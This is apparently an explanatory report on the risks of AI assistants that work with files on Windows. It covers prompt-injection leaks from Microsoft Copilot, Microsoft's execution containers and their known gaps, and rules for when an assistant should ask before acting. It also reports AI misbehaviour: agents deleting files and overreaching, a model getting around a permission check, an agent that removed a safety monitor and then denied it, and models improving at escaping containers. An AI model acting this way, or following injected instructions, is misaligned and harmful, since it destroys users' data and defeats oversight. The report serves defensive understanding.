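None of these assistants came built into Windows or an Adobe program. Coding agents are prominent partly because they run commands that can delete thousands of files at once and bypass the Recycle Bin. Copilot's absence is only weak evidence that it is safer with files, because its file features on the PC have mostly been in testing or unreleased, and few people could have lost anything to them. The cases of the photos and the lecture notes are the most relevant to Copilot, because Microsoft wants it to tidy desktops and edit documents.

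Copilot's best documented failures are leaks of private data through prompt injection.

### Why a model can mistake data for instructions

Well-written ordinary software separates commands from data. When someone types a name into a web form, the program passes it to the database as a value, and the database stores it even if it looks like a command. A language model has no such separation, because it receives the user's request and an email's contents as a single text. The software can put markers around the email to show where it came from, but the markers are part of the same text. Training makes the model more likely to treat the marked text as data but doesn't guarantee it.

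Some instructions in a document are legitimate, so an assistant can't ignore them all. A user might ask it to fill in a form according to the notes on the form's second page. To draft replies to a user's email, the assistant has to consider what each sender wants, and Anthropic uses this task as an example of how a malicious email could mislead an assistant. The assistant has to judge whether an instruction serves the user's request, and it will sometimes judge wrongly.

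Browsing makes assistants more vulnerable to hidden instructions. Anthropic points out that any page, embedded document or advertisement could contain malicious instructions, and that a browser agent can take many actions an attacker might exploit, such as filling in forms and downloading files.

### Three conditions for theft

Prompt injection creates a serious risk of data theft when an assistant can access private data, reads content that outsiders can write, and can send data out. The programmer Simon Willison has called this combination the "lethal trifecta". The theft depends on all three because the attacker plants instructions in the outside content to make the assistant send out the private data.

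The receipts errand meets all of these conditions because the mailbox is private, the PDFs come from strangers, and the job ends with an email. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* gives a similar example from OpenAI, in which an agent reviewing email finds hidden instructions to forward sensitive documents. OpenAI's Atlas browser can send email and open files online much as its signed-in user can, so the agent could comply.

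Even an assistant that only answers questions and can't send messages can leak data, because any contact with an outside server can carry data out. eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces New Safeguards in ChatGPT to Prevent AI Prompt Injection* describes one response, a Lockdown Mode that OpenAI announced in February 2026. The mode limits or disables risky features such as web browsing, which makes leaks harder but also makes ChatGPT less useful.

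The combination makes data theft possible, but an injection can do other damage, such as deleting a folder or changing a figure, even if the assistant has no way to send data out.

### EchoLeak and later Copilot flaws

*EchoLeak* (2025) examines the first known flaw of this type in a widely used assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot. An outsider could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it could leak private information from email and files without the employee clicking anything. Copilot had a classifier to detect injections, filters on its output, and restrictions on what its pages could load, but these didn't prevent the leak. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers didn't need to install anything.

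In 2026, the security company Varonis combined three bugs into an attack called SearchLeak, which put data from inboxes, OneDrive and the company file service SharePoint at risk, according to *Hackers turn Microsoft 365 Copilot into a one-click data theft tool* (Fadilpašić, 2026). *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the victim had to click once. *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing* (Okemwa, 2026) adds that the attack exposed login codes, the short numbers that people enter after a password.

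In August Varonis reported another leak, CoSnitch, covered in TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*.

In July, *Microsoft Copilot’s ‘Word worm’ still works 144 days after disclosure* (Constantin, 2026) described the flaw most relevant to editing. Hidden instructions in a Word document could make Copilot alter a report without telling the user. Copilot would also copy the instructions into the finished file, so they could affect the next document made from it. A recipient would have no reason to suspect an attack, because the report came from a colleague.

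| Flaw | Reported | Possible effect | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | 2025 | Theft of email and file contents, with no click | Microsoft fixed it on its servers |
| SearchLeak | June 2026 | Theft of email, files and login codes, after one click | A patch was available in June |
| "Word worm" | July 2026 | Altered reports, and spread to other documents | Two fixes had not closed the underlying flaw by July 30 |
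| CoSnitch | August 2026 | Theft of sensitive data | Microsoft fixed it on its servers |
| ReLeak, three flaws | December 2026 | Theft of work data, with no click | Microsoft fixed them on September 17, November 11 and November 15 |

*Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes the three ReLeak methods as similar, yet Microsoft needed three separate repairs over two months. AIAIAI.FYI notes that a documented block on outgoing traffic also failed. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Cato's researchers, who had exposed a similar flaw a year earlier, as concluding that "too little progress has been made". Cato's parent company sells security products and benefits from such warnings, but the dates in the table support the complaint. Microsoft has repaired most of the reported flaws, but researchers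 have kept finding similar ones.

### How often injections succeed

AI companies now publish the share of test attacks that succeed. That share varies widely with the setting and how many attempts the attacker gets.

| Model and setting | Attempts allowed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding, no safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, screen control, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
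| Claude Opus 4.6, screen control, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, screen control, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 2.0% |

The February 2026 figures for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat. A single number can mislead, since the same model was immune in one setting and highly vulnerable in another. Safeguards outside the model, such as a classifier that scans incoming text, reduced the success rate after 200 attempts by about a quarter. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed. The lower reported figure of 78.6% suggests that the model consistently resisted some attacks and was weak against others.

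Opus 5, released in July 2026, did much better. Anthropic says the model's largest safety gains in agent tasks were in resisting injections, across coding, screen control and browsing. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. This is a strong result, but it doesn't prove that attacks never work. If 2% of attacks worked, there would still be about a 7% chance that none of 129 independent attacks succeeded. Mythos 5.1, released in September, resisted injections better than any earlier Claude model on an outside benchmark. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol.

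Much of this progress comes from automated test attacks. OpenAI trained a language model to find weaknesses in Atlas before criminals do. Anthropic tests its browser agent with an attacker that tries and combines many known techniques. This approach works best against attacks that resemble the ones in training. Criminals can study the finished product and look for new ones. They can also send the same email to 100,000 people, and even a 0.1% success rate would then produce 100 victims. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

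These rates are for models alone or in their makers' own software. They don't measure how often an attack on Copilot or an Adobe assistant would succeed, because that also depends on which documents the product gives the model and where the product can send data.

### Which failures better models reduce

The most reliable way to reduce errors is to improve the model. Agents' scores on short desktop tasks roughly doubled in about a year, and an agent that interprets the screen more accurately is less likely to delete the wrong folder. But the remaining errors may do more damage, because people will give a better agent longer jobs and check it less often.

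Training can reduce overreach, as Anthropic's results on explicit constraints suggest, but greater skill alone can increase it. In OS-BLIND, the larger open models tended to do more harm than the smaller ones, and a less capable agent than Operator would have failed to buy the eggs. Some people who ask for cheap eggs would be pleased if the assistant bought them, and others would be annoyed. If nothing in the user's files or past requests shows which the user would prefer, even a more intelligent assistant has to ask or guess.

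Published injection rates have fallen sharply, so better models clearly help against injection as well as errors. They help less against injection because an attacker whose email stops working can write another. Better models also can't repair faults in the software around them, such as the bugs that Varonis combined in SearchLeak. If an assistant has access to a mailbox, even a very low injection rate leaves some chance of a leak, and the surest way to prevent one is to restrict what the assistant can read and where it can send data.

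## Limits enforced by the operating system

A user can tell an assistant to work only in the Downloads folder, and a good model will usually comply. But the model can misread that instruction, lose track of it during a long task, or treat text hidden in a stranger's PDF as permission to ignore it. If Windows blocks the assistant's access to other folders, the assistant can't open tax returns stored there, even if the model makes one of these mistakes.

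File permissions in Windows are much older than AI assistants. Every program on Windows runs under an account. When the program tries to open a file, Windows checks that account against the file's access control list, which records who may read or change the file. If the list doesn't allow the access, Windows returns an error. The same check stops one user of a family PC from opening another's documents. The language model takes no part in the check, so misleading the model with a prompt injection doesn't change the result.

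The check is also crude because Windows can identify different folders but can't distinguish a receipt from a plumber's estimate or detect a wrong total.

### The agent's own account and desktop

If an assistant ran under the user's account, Windows would normally let it open anything the user can open. According to Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025), Copilot Actions instead uses a separate account that Windows creates for the agent. This account has no administrator rights, and the user shares folders with it much as they would with another person who uses the same PC.

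The new account starts with some access. Microsoft notes that agents can open any folder that is open to all signed-in users, such as the public folders. If a household kept passport scans in a public folder, every agent on the PC could open them.

The agent works in the agent workspace, a separate session that cuts it off from the user's screen, clipboard, keyboard and mouse, according to Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026). An agent that misbehaves should be unable to read a password the user has just copied or type into the user's banking window. Registered connectors normally run in the workspace too. Confining an agent to two folders would achieve little if it could call a connector that reaches the whole disk.

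Agents that integrate with Windows must also carry a digital signature from a trusted source. The signature shows who published the agent and that nobody has altered it since, and it lets Microsoft block an agent that turns out to be harmful. A signed agent can still make mistakes, such as deleting the wrong folder, and the signature doesn't cover the PDFs the agent reads.

The separate account also makes logs more useful, because Windows can record the agent's actions under the agent's own name. Under Microsoft's principles, Windows should be able to verify those actions with a tamper-evident log, in which any later change leaves a trace. This is a design goal, and the preview may not have had such a log. For agents that run in the user's own session, as many coding agents do, Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes tagging the agent's processes instead. Without a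 separate account or a tag, Windows might record the deletion of 48,000 files only under the user's account.

### Consent for personal folders

When the preview began in November 2025, one setting controlled access to personal files. Once it was on, Windows let any agent read and write files in the six personal folders, from Documents to Videos, if the agent needed them. To withdraw that access, the user had to turn off all the agent features. This was hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement a month earlier that an agent would get only the resources the user explicitly allowed.

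An update in early December 2025 made Windows ask the user before giving an agent access to the six folders. This was probably the separate consent that Windows Latest described. Each agent also got its own settings page, where the user could choose to always allow access, have Windows ask every time, or never allow it.

The update was an improvement because a user could now give one agent access and refuse another, but the choice still covered all six folders. Someone who wanted help with the receipts in Downloads also had to share the family photos and everything in Documents. Microsoft's own principles call for privileges that are "granular, specific and time bound", and permanent access to six folders meets none of these criteria. The file features Microsoft demonstrated in November 2026 came closer to the time limit by offering permission only for the session.

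### Full Disk Access on the Mac

Since 2019, well before agents arrived, Apple's macOS has required separate permission for an app to open files in Desktop, Documents or Downloads. A user could therefore let an assistant read Downloads and refuse access to the other two.

Apple also has a much broader permission, Full Disk Access, which it introduced in 2018. In 2025, it let an app read nearly all of the user's data, including email, messages, browsing history and backups. Apps couldn't get it through an ordinary pop-up, so the user had to turn it on in System Settings. A backup program needs this much access because it has to copy everything, but an assistant that files receipts needs far less. A coding agent could also get the permission indirectly if the user started it in Terminal, the Mac's program for typed commands, and had already given Terminal Full Disk Access, perhaps years earlier.

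### What an execution container restricts

Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) let a developer set much narrower limits than six folders. Cloud Native Now's *Microsoft Introduces Execution Containers to Keep AI Agents in Check* describes MXC as a kit that developers build into their own software, not a product that people buy. It became generally available on October 7, 2026.

Developers and company administrators write the policy, a structured text file that lists what the contained program may use. According to Microsoft, it can cover:

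- **Files:** which folders the program may read, and which it may also change.
- **Network:** whether the program may connect to other computers, and to which ones.
- **Interface:** whether it may use the clipboard, the display and graphical windows.

The developer also chooses whether the container holds only the code a model wrote, a single tool, or the entire agent.

Holmwood (2026), in *MXC Internals*, read the source code of the June preview and traced how Windows turns a policy into limits. The default method on Windows gives the contained program an identity of its own, so the ordinary access check can treat it differently from the user. In outline it works like this:

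1. MXC creates an identity for the container. At first this identity has almost no access to anything.
2. It opens the folders in the policy to that identity. On some PCs it does this by adding temporary entries to the folders' access control lists.
3. It adds firewall rules that apply only to that identity, so the rest of the PC keeps its normal connection.
4. It creates the program in a suspended state, attaches the limits on the clipboard and windows, and only then lets the program run.
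5. When the program ends, MXC removes the temporary entries.

Because of the order in step 4, the program never runs without limits. MXC also withholds the settings that a program normally inherits from the software that started it. Developers often keep passwords for online services in these settings.

A second method, session isolation, gives the agent its own Windows account, as the agent workspace did. It suits long jobs that need their own desktop, while the lighter default method suits quick runs of code.

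### A website policy and a receipts policy

*Microsoft Execution Containers*, the company's announcement of the October release, gives the example of a coding agent updating a website. The agent needs to read and change the website's files and run the tools that build and test it. It may also need to read the live server's configuration, but shouldn't change it. Without a container, the agent might edit the configuration to finish faster and take down the site. A container lets the agent read the configuration, but Windows should block any attempt to edit it, regardless of what the model or a plug-in outputs.

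This is a good example of overreach because nobody is attacking the agent, and changing the configuration might be the fastest way to do the task. The container prevents the change without anyone having to work out what the user meant.

A policy for the receipts errand could look like this:

| Resource | Access | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads | Read only | The assistant has to find and read the receipts |
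| Existing monthly folders | Read only | They show how the user files things |
| A new, empty folder | Read and write | The assistant puts its sorted copies and a draft of the email here |
| Other personal files | None | The errand doesn't need them |
| Network | None | The user sends the email |
| Clipboard and other windows | None | The errand doesn't need them |
| Running time | 15 minutes | A run that goes wrong will stop |

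The assistant copies the receipts under this policy because moving them would require permission to remove files from Downloads. In the code Holmwood examined, permission to change a folder included permission to delete from it, so a policy couldn't allow changes but forbid deletion. Copying leaves the user with duplicates to clear up, but the assistant can't destroy an original by mistake.

The email is harder to restrict. A policy could allow a connection to the user's mail service, but it couldn't specify the accountant as the only recipient, so an assistant able to email the total to the accountant could also email the whole folder to a stranger. Blocking the network removes one of the three conditions for data theft, but the user then has to send the email.

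If the model runs online, part of the assistant has to send it the text of the receipts. The developer could leave that part outside the container and put the file tools inside. The container would then protect the files from damage but wouldn't keep their contents on the PC.

### When Windows refuses

When the operating system refuses an action, the model receives an error, as it does for any other failed step in the loop. Millward reports that agents will be able to explain which permission they lacked, ask the user or an administrator for it where the software supports this, or choose a safe alternative.

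Suppose the assistant tries to compare its $382 total with the bank statement in Documents. The policy above would block it. The assistant could honestly tell the user that it hadn't made the comparison, but the total would still be wrong. It could instead ask to read that one statement, and granting this seems reasonable as long as the network stays blocked. Tight limits can therefore prevent good checks as well as bad actions, and the person who writes the policy won't foresee every case.

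An agent can also try to get around a refusal, as Anthropic's model did in rare cases with a broken permission check. Inside a sound container, this shouldn't give the agent any more access, because it can't change the policy. But it could still misuse the access it has. For example, the website agent could add an instruction to the website's files that changes the server configuration the next time somebody publishes the site. Windows would allow the edit because the agent has permission to change those files.

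### Entra, Intune and Agent 365

A company's administrator can set limits for everyone's agents through several Microsoft services. Entra handles accounts and sign-in, Intune manages the settings of employees' devices, and Agent 365 keeps a register of the agents in use. Microsoft (2026) reports that organizations registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365 between its launch in May 2026 and November. That count includes agents on other companies' platforms, so it is a poor measure of agent use on Windows PCs.

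If an employee installs an agent that the company hasn't approved, Intune can mark the PC as noncompliant, and an Entra rule then blocks the PC from company data until the employee removes the agent (Microsoft, 2026). This response is blunt because it locks out the employee along with the agent. Intune identifies the agent by a product code from its installer, so it could presumably miss an agent that doesn't use that kind of installer.

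If an agent has its own identity, the firm could restrict a risky agent while the employee kept working. For approved agents, Intune can set which files and network addresses their containers may reach. Microsoft's *A guide to governing local AI agents with Intune* (2026) advises companies to find out which agents they have, decide how to handle them, and then apply controls that match each agent's approved use.

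Many of these parts were unfinished in early December 2026:

| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| Execution containers, default method on Windows | Generally available since October 2026 |
| Execution containers based on virtual machines | Experimental |
| Learning mode, which observes an agent before any limits apply | Generally available |
| Intune limits on containers' files and network | Preview, for supported agents |
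| Blocking PCs that have unapproved agents | Public preview |
| Agent 365 | Available since May 2026 |
| Entra identities for agents on other companies' platforms | Preview, with the rollout due to finish in December |
| Entra telling a local agent's activity from its user's | Promised "soon" in October 2026 |

In *Microsoft Ignite 2026: the Intune bits of the Book of News*, Burgerhout (2026), who specializes in Intune, wrote that learning mode deserves more attention. It lets a company find out what an agent depends on before blocking anything. Burgerhout also noted that Microsoft hadn't explained how it discovers agents or what counts as one. By November 20, Nair (2026) had published *MXC Containment Policies To Control AI Agent Permissions And Access*, a guide to the Intune limits for administrators. The blocking of unapproved agents was still in preview on December 5, according to KBY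 Technologies' *Intune Software Compliance Policy for AI Agents*.

### Mistakes inside the boundary

A container limits where an assistant can do harm, but doesn't control what it does there. Under the receipts policy, the assistant can still count the restaurant bill twice, put the Sydney invoice in April and draft an email with the wrong total, all without exceeding its permissions.

Two file losses in 2026 show where containment helps and where it is limited. A container that held only the test copy might well have stopped Claude Code from deleting the 48,000 project files. It would probably have helped less with William Baude's lecture notes, because Claude needed access to his documents to renumber the pages. He got the notes back from Dropbox copies that Claude could not reach, and keeping copies out of reach is also a kind of containment.

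Broad policies weaken the protection further. A container that gives an agent access to the whole Documents folder and allows any network connection still protects Windows itself, but not the user's documents, which most people care about more. Developers will be tempted to write such policies because the agent seems to work better when fewer of its actions are refused, and users complain less. In June, Microsoft warned that its own kit sometimes generated "overly permissive" policies.

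Holmwood found in the code for session isolation that when a developer shared a folder, Windows also shared everything beneath it, so sharing a drive's top folder would have given the agent the entire drive. Microsoft's programmers described the result as "catastrophic" in a comment and added a filter that silently drops such requests. They called the filter an emergency measure and listed ways of writing a folder's location that it would miss.

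One way to narrow a policy is to record what a program uses and allow only that. MXC has an audit mode for this, described in *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, a developer's notes on the project. The container is off during recording, so Microsoft warns against auditing untrusted code. The method suits ordinary programs better than agents, which may need different files each time. For example, a policy recorded while the assistant filed April's receipts might block it from filing May's.

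### What home users get

Almost no home users will write a policy file, and Microsoft doesn't expect them to. They depend on each agent's developer to write a good one and have no easy way to judge it. They see only a request to share some folders.

These limits also depend on whether the developer uses containers. The agents that supported MXC in October 2026 included OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and OpenClaw, and Microsoft expected Claude Code, Manus and others to follow. These are mostly tools for programmers and enthusiasts. Millward doesn't list Adobe's assistants, or the Copilot app that Microsoft wants to use to move people's files, in either group. Copilot may have other protection, such as the permission window in the Ignite demonstration, but Microsoft should say plainly whether the app runs in a container and what the policy allows.

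Ready-made policies would help more than better tools for writing them. For example, Windows could let users choose "read this folder and save copies in that one, with no internet". Users could understand that option without knowing what a container is, and it would be enough for a lot of filing and file conversion.

### How strong the walls are

Containers also differ in how hard they are to escape. With the default method, the agent's code runs on the same copy of Windows as everything else, so a flaw in the core of Windows could let it escape. A virtual machine runs its own copy of an operating system, and the hypervisor, a much smaller layer of software, separates it from the rest of the PC. An attacker usually has to get past the hypervisor as well.

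In June 2026 Microsoft acknowledged research showing that language models are getting better at escaping from containers, and recommended small virtual machines for sensitive data and untrusted code. According to the notes on MXC, one of these can start in about a tenth of a second and needs about 100 MB of memory, so slow startup is less of a reason to avoid them than it used to be. They were still experimental after the October release. Microsoft also offers companies Windows 365 for Agents, where a compromised agent damages only a disposable cloud PC.

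The company generally replies that different jobs need different containers. That is reasonable, since a virtual machine can make it awkward to work on the user's own files and programs. But it leaves the choice of container to developers, many of whom will pick the default.

In 2025 Microsoft said that it would defend the boundaries underlying the agent workspace, meaning that it would treat a way out as a security flaw to repair. But in June 2026 it warned that nobody should yet treat any MXC policy as a security boundary. It removed that warning on October 6, the day before the stable release. By then it had fixed some of the known gaps, and containers on Windows could block a particular folder inside a permitted one. The notes' author still regards MXC as protection against accidents rather than determined attackers, because no isolation method changed when Microsoft removed the warning.

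Few independent assessments exist. Holmwood set out to document how the isolation works, not to test whether it is effective, and the code has changed since. When programmers debated the October release on the discussion site Hacker News, one had almost no confidence in the code, which he thought read as if a language model had been prompted to make things work at all costs. Another claimed to have escaped from a container but gave no evidence when asked. Simon Willison objected that MXC couldn't limit a Mac program to particular websites, which a similar tool from Anthropic can do.

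Those comments are weak evidence either way. Microsoft has published the source code, so outside researchers can test the containers thoroughly. A company that plans to give agents confidential files would do well to wait for their results. A container that stops only accidents is still useful to a home user with a folder of receipts, who is more likely to lose the receipts by accident than through an attack.

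## When an assistant should ask before acting

An execution container can block an assistant from opening a user's tax returns, but it can't determine whether a hotel bill belongs in March or April. For each action that Windows allows, the assistant can go ahead, ask the user first, or decline. Asking about every file would save the user no time, but an assistant that never asked would eventually make a mistake, such as emailing the wrong person.

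### Horvitz's two thresholds

Microsoft's researchers worked on this choice long before they had language models. In 1999, Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* described LookOut, an experimental assistant for the mail program Outlook. When someone opened an email, LookOut estimated how likely the person was to want to schedule something because of it. It based the estimate on about 1,000 earlier messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked whether the person wanted help, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the person to correct.

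Horvitz based the choice on expected utility, which is the average value of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by how likely they are. Suppose p is the probability that the user wants help. Then:

expected value of acting = p × (value if the user wants help) + (1 − p) × (value if the user doesn't)

The same formula works for asking and for doing nothing. Horvitz put the values on a scale from 0 to 1. These are invented ones:

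| Option | Value if the user wants help | Value if the user doesn't | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 | p |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 + 0.1p |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1 | 1 − 0.6p |

With these values, doing nothing is best when p is below about 0.29, asking is best between 0.29 and 0.89, and acting is best above 0.89. A question is a small nuisance whether or not the user wants help, so asking is best in the middle range, where either acting or doing nothing could be badly wrong.

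The thresholds depend on the situation. An unwanted calendar window is more annoying to someone who is concentrating on another task, so LookOut would need stronger evidence that the user wants one before opening it. Someone in a hurry loses more when LookOut doesn't help, which lowers the threshold for acting. Users could set the values used to calculate the two thresholds, or set the thresholds directly.

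Horvitz also recommended that a system do less when it is unsure, but do it correctly. If LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week and let the user choose. Leaving the accountant's email as a draft follows the same principle.

### A rule for asking

LookOut offered help that nobody had requested, so doing nothing was often the right choice. The rule is simpler when someone has told an assistant to file receipts, because that person wants something done and the doubt is whether a particular action is the right one.

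Suppose the action is right with probability p, a wrong action costs c, and a question costs q. Acting without asking then costs (1 − p)c on average. Asking costs q, if the user always answers correctly and the assistant does what the user says. So asking is worth it when:

(1 − p)c > q

This is Horvitz's upper threshold with most of the values set to zero. Equivalently, the assistant should act without asking only if its confidence p is at least 1 − q/c.

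Take an assistant that is right 98% of the time and a question that uses up 10 seconds of the user's attention:

| Action | Cost of a mistake | Average cost of acting | Better choice | Confidence needed to skip the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a receipt | 60 seconds to find it and move it back | 1.2 seconds | Act | 83% |
| Email the total | 2 hours to sort out a message to the wrong person | 144 seconds | Ask | 99.9% |

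The assistant is equally confident in both cases, which differ only in how long a mistake would take to fix. At 98% confidence, asking first and acting without asking break even when a mistake would take 500 seconds (a little over eight minutes) to fix.

Users don't always answer correctly, though. Someone asked to approve an email to "J. Reed" may click "Yes" without noticing that it's the wrong J. Reed. If the user catches only a fraction d of the errors, asking costs q plus the errors that get through, which is q + (1 − d)(1 − p)c. That is less than the cost of acting when:

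d(1 − p)c > q

For the email, asking saves time on average if the user catches at least about 7% of wrong addresses, because asking takes 10 seconds and acting without asking loses an average of 144 seconds. A user who catches half of them still loses an average of 72 seconds per email to the errors they miss. If a mistake would lose the user 20 minutes, acting without asking loses an average of 24 seconds, so the user has to catch at least 42% of errors for the question to be worthwhile.

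The value of d isn't fixed either, and it probably falls as the user sees more prompts, an effect called approval fatigue. A needless question about a folder therefore wastes ten seconds and may also make the user less careful with the next question, which could be about money.

### What the rule leaves out

The two hours in the example are the sender's time. If the email contains a client's medical receipts, most of the harm falls on the client and can't be measured in hours of the user's time. An assistant that considered only the effects on its user would ask too rarely when a mistake could hurt somebody else.

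The rule also needs a good estimate of p, which the model may not have. Suppose the model is 99.9% confident in the accountant's address when the true figure is 98%. It calculates that sending the email without asking will lose an average of 7.2 seconds, which is less than the time a question takes, so it sends the email. The true average loss is 144 seconds. Prompt injection makes this worse, because hidden text in a PDF can make the wrong address look certain. A fixed requirement to ask before every email doesn't depend on the model's confidence, which is a good argument for having one, even though some of the questions will be unnecessary.

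A request for approval is more useful when it includes details the user can check. "Send this email?" is easy to approve without thinking, while "Send $382 to dana.reed@example.com, an address you haven't used before?" shows the amount and flags the new address. Asking for missing information, such as which date on a hotel bill to use, can help more than asking for approval, because the answer corrects the plan and may apply to every other hotel bill in the folder.

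The assistant should decline a request, rather than ask about it, when no answer from the user would make the action acceptable. For example, a user has no right to let the assistant open a colleague's private messages, so asking "Are you sure?" achieves nothing. Declining also makes sense when the request is impossible, like the one in BLIND-ACT to set aside 20,000 GB on a 54 GB disk. The assistant should then say clearly what it hasn't done.

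### Rules for irreversible actions

The documents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have published on how their models should behave all bear on when a model should check with a person. Several of their rules amount to judgments about p, c and q, although the documents don't contain a formula like the one above.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* called for extra care with effects that are difficult or impossible to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file. It also described a model that is told "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files. OpenAI listed this as a misunderstanding of the task, separately from mistakes in carrying it out. Asking the user a question can clear up a misunderstanding, but it does little to keep a model that understands the task from clicking the wrong button.

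OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. According to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the new list of risks puts both kinds of failure under one heading. Mowshowitz would have listed them separately.

The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec requires "explicit and specific" permission for two kinds of side effects, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report. These are large burdens on the user that go beyond what the request naturally implies, and effects on other people that go beyond what social norms allow. If a user asked only where eggs were cheap, buying them would probably need permission because of the burden on the user.

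OpenAI also made it possible to waive this principle. The Model Spec gives each rule a level of authority, and the principle on side effects has moved from root, the top level, to user level. Nobody in a conversation can override a root rule, but a user can explicitly override a user-level one. Mowshowitz was sorry to see the principle demoted, though he reports that when he asked Claude Opus, it answered that the change made no practical difference. Letting people waive the rule for their own files is reasonable, since they bear the consequences. It's harder to justify for effects on other people, who have no part in the conversation, though other rules in the document still limit harm to them.

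*OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a good example from the new text, an agent that pays invoices automatically but asks first if the bank details on an invoice have changed. Under the rule, the change lowers p because altered bank details are a common sign of fraud, and c is the whole payment. The agent pays routine invoices without asking, so the user is more likely to look closely at the unusual one.

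In another example, a user who once asked for help resisting impulsive orders of sweets now wants to order a lava cake. The new instruction is clear, but the earlier one raises doubt about whether to follow it. The assistant should ask whether the user means to make an exception or would rather wait a little. Placing the order at once and flatly refusing both count as violations.

Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons at once, so they help little with difficult cases. The invoice is one of these examples. A harder case would be a supplier of ten years whose new details arrive in the usual format, from the usual address, on the day the payment is due.

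Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies less on rules, and Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character with OpenAI's principles of action. Its advice on when to ask is still fairly concrete. Stopping to wait for a person can take a lot of time in a long task, so it says Claude should look for ways to reduce the delay, such as posing a question and continuing with other work, or making its choices clear and reversible. It advises special caution before destructive actions, and says that the moment just before one is generally when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay. This is close to the asking rule put into words. The advice to continue with other work adds to that rule, because an assistant that files the other receipts while it waits for an answer about the hotel bill loses less time by asking.

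### Scope and stopping

The companies also want models to fill in some details without asking. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* says that a model working as an agent should do this while carefully controlling its effects on the real world. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which introduced the October version, argues that more capable models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. But overreach often begins with filling in a detail. For example, an agent might attach a bank statement to support a total because it judges that the accountant would find it useful.

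Under OpenAI's new rules, according to Mowshowitz, a model shouldn't get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden step or doing it indirectly, which would rule out an agent starting a helper agent to do what it may not do itself. A model also shouldn't treat its guess about what the user would eventually want as a decision the user has already made. If a user dictates an angry email, the model can point out that the user may regret it, but the user decides whether to send it.

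The three documents largely agree about stopping. OpenAI put its new principle at the root level, so no user can switch it off. 日本時事新聞 reports that a model must pause or abandon a task when an authorized person tells it to, even if the model is confident that continuing would be better. It must also treat the side effects of its actions as real when the task looks like a test, unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise. Without that rule, an agent that suspected it was in a simulation could send a real email without asking first. Anthropic's constitution lets Claude object to being stopped or corrected, but not resist by illegitimate means such as deception or sabotage.

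Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026. The draft is 37 pages long (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, described it as a constitution of sorts for future models. THE Journal, a technology magazine for educators, reported that the draft ranks human control above finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Under that rule, an assistant that reaches a step it has no permission to take should leave the task unfinished and report this, even if it could see a way around the obstacle.

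The draft has little bearing on Copilot so far. In September, Microsoft was still asking for comments on it (Woollacott, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, 2026). The company hadn't used the draft in training and intended a revised version to guide models from 2027. The draft also covers only Microsoft's own models, while the Copilot app lets people choose between models from several companies. A user who switches models may therefore get a different company's rules about when to ask.

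Models don't always follow the rules their developers publish. OpenAI says its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). A week before the new version of the spec came out, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. The software around the model should therefore itself require the user's approval for actions as consequential as a payment, regardless of the model's output.

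### Copilot Cowork's switch

Copilot Cowork has fixed approval rules. By default, it asks for permission before certain actions, including writing files, according to Brink's *Enable or Disable Copilot Cowork to Automatically Take Actions in Copilot app* (2026), a guide on the Windows 11 Forum. A switch called "Allow Cowork to take actions on your behalf" lets it do some tasks automatically, such as opening browser tabs, taking screenshots and interacting with web pages. The setting can apply to one account or to everyone who uses the PC.

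The switch doesn't cover everything. Copilot always asks for approval or hands control back to the user for these actions:

- Purchases and other payments.
- Sending personal information, such as a name or address, to an outside website.
- Actions that involve other people, such as sending an email.
- Changes to accounts, which include deleting files, modifying cloud storage and canceling subscriptions.
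- Sensitive matters, such as health forms, government documents and security settings.

These categories mostly match what the asking rule would recommend for an assistant that is right 98% of the time:

| Action | What Cowork does | What the rule suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Open a browser tab | Goes ahead if the switch is on | Act |
| Write a new file | Asks by default | Act, since the user can delete the file |
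| Move a receipt between OneDrive folders | Probably always asks | Act |
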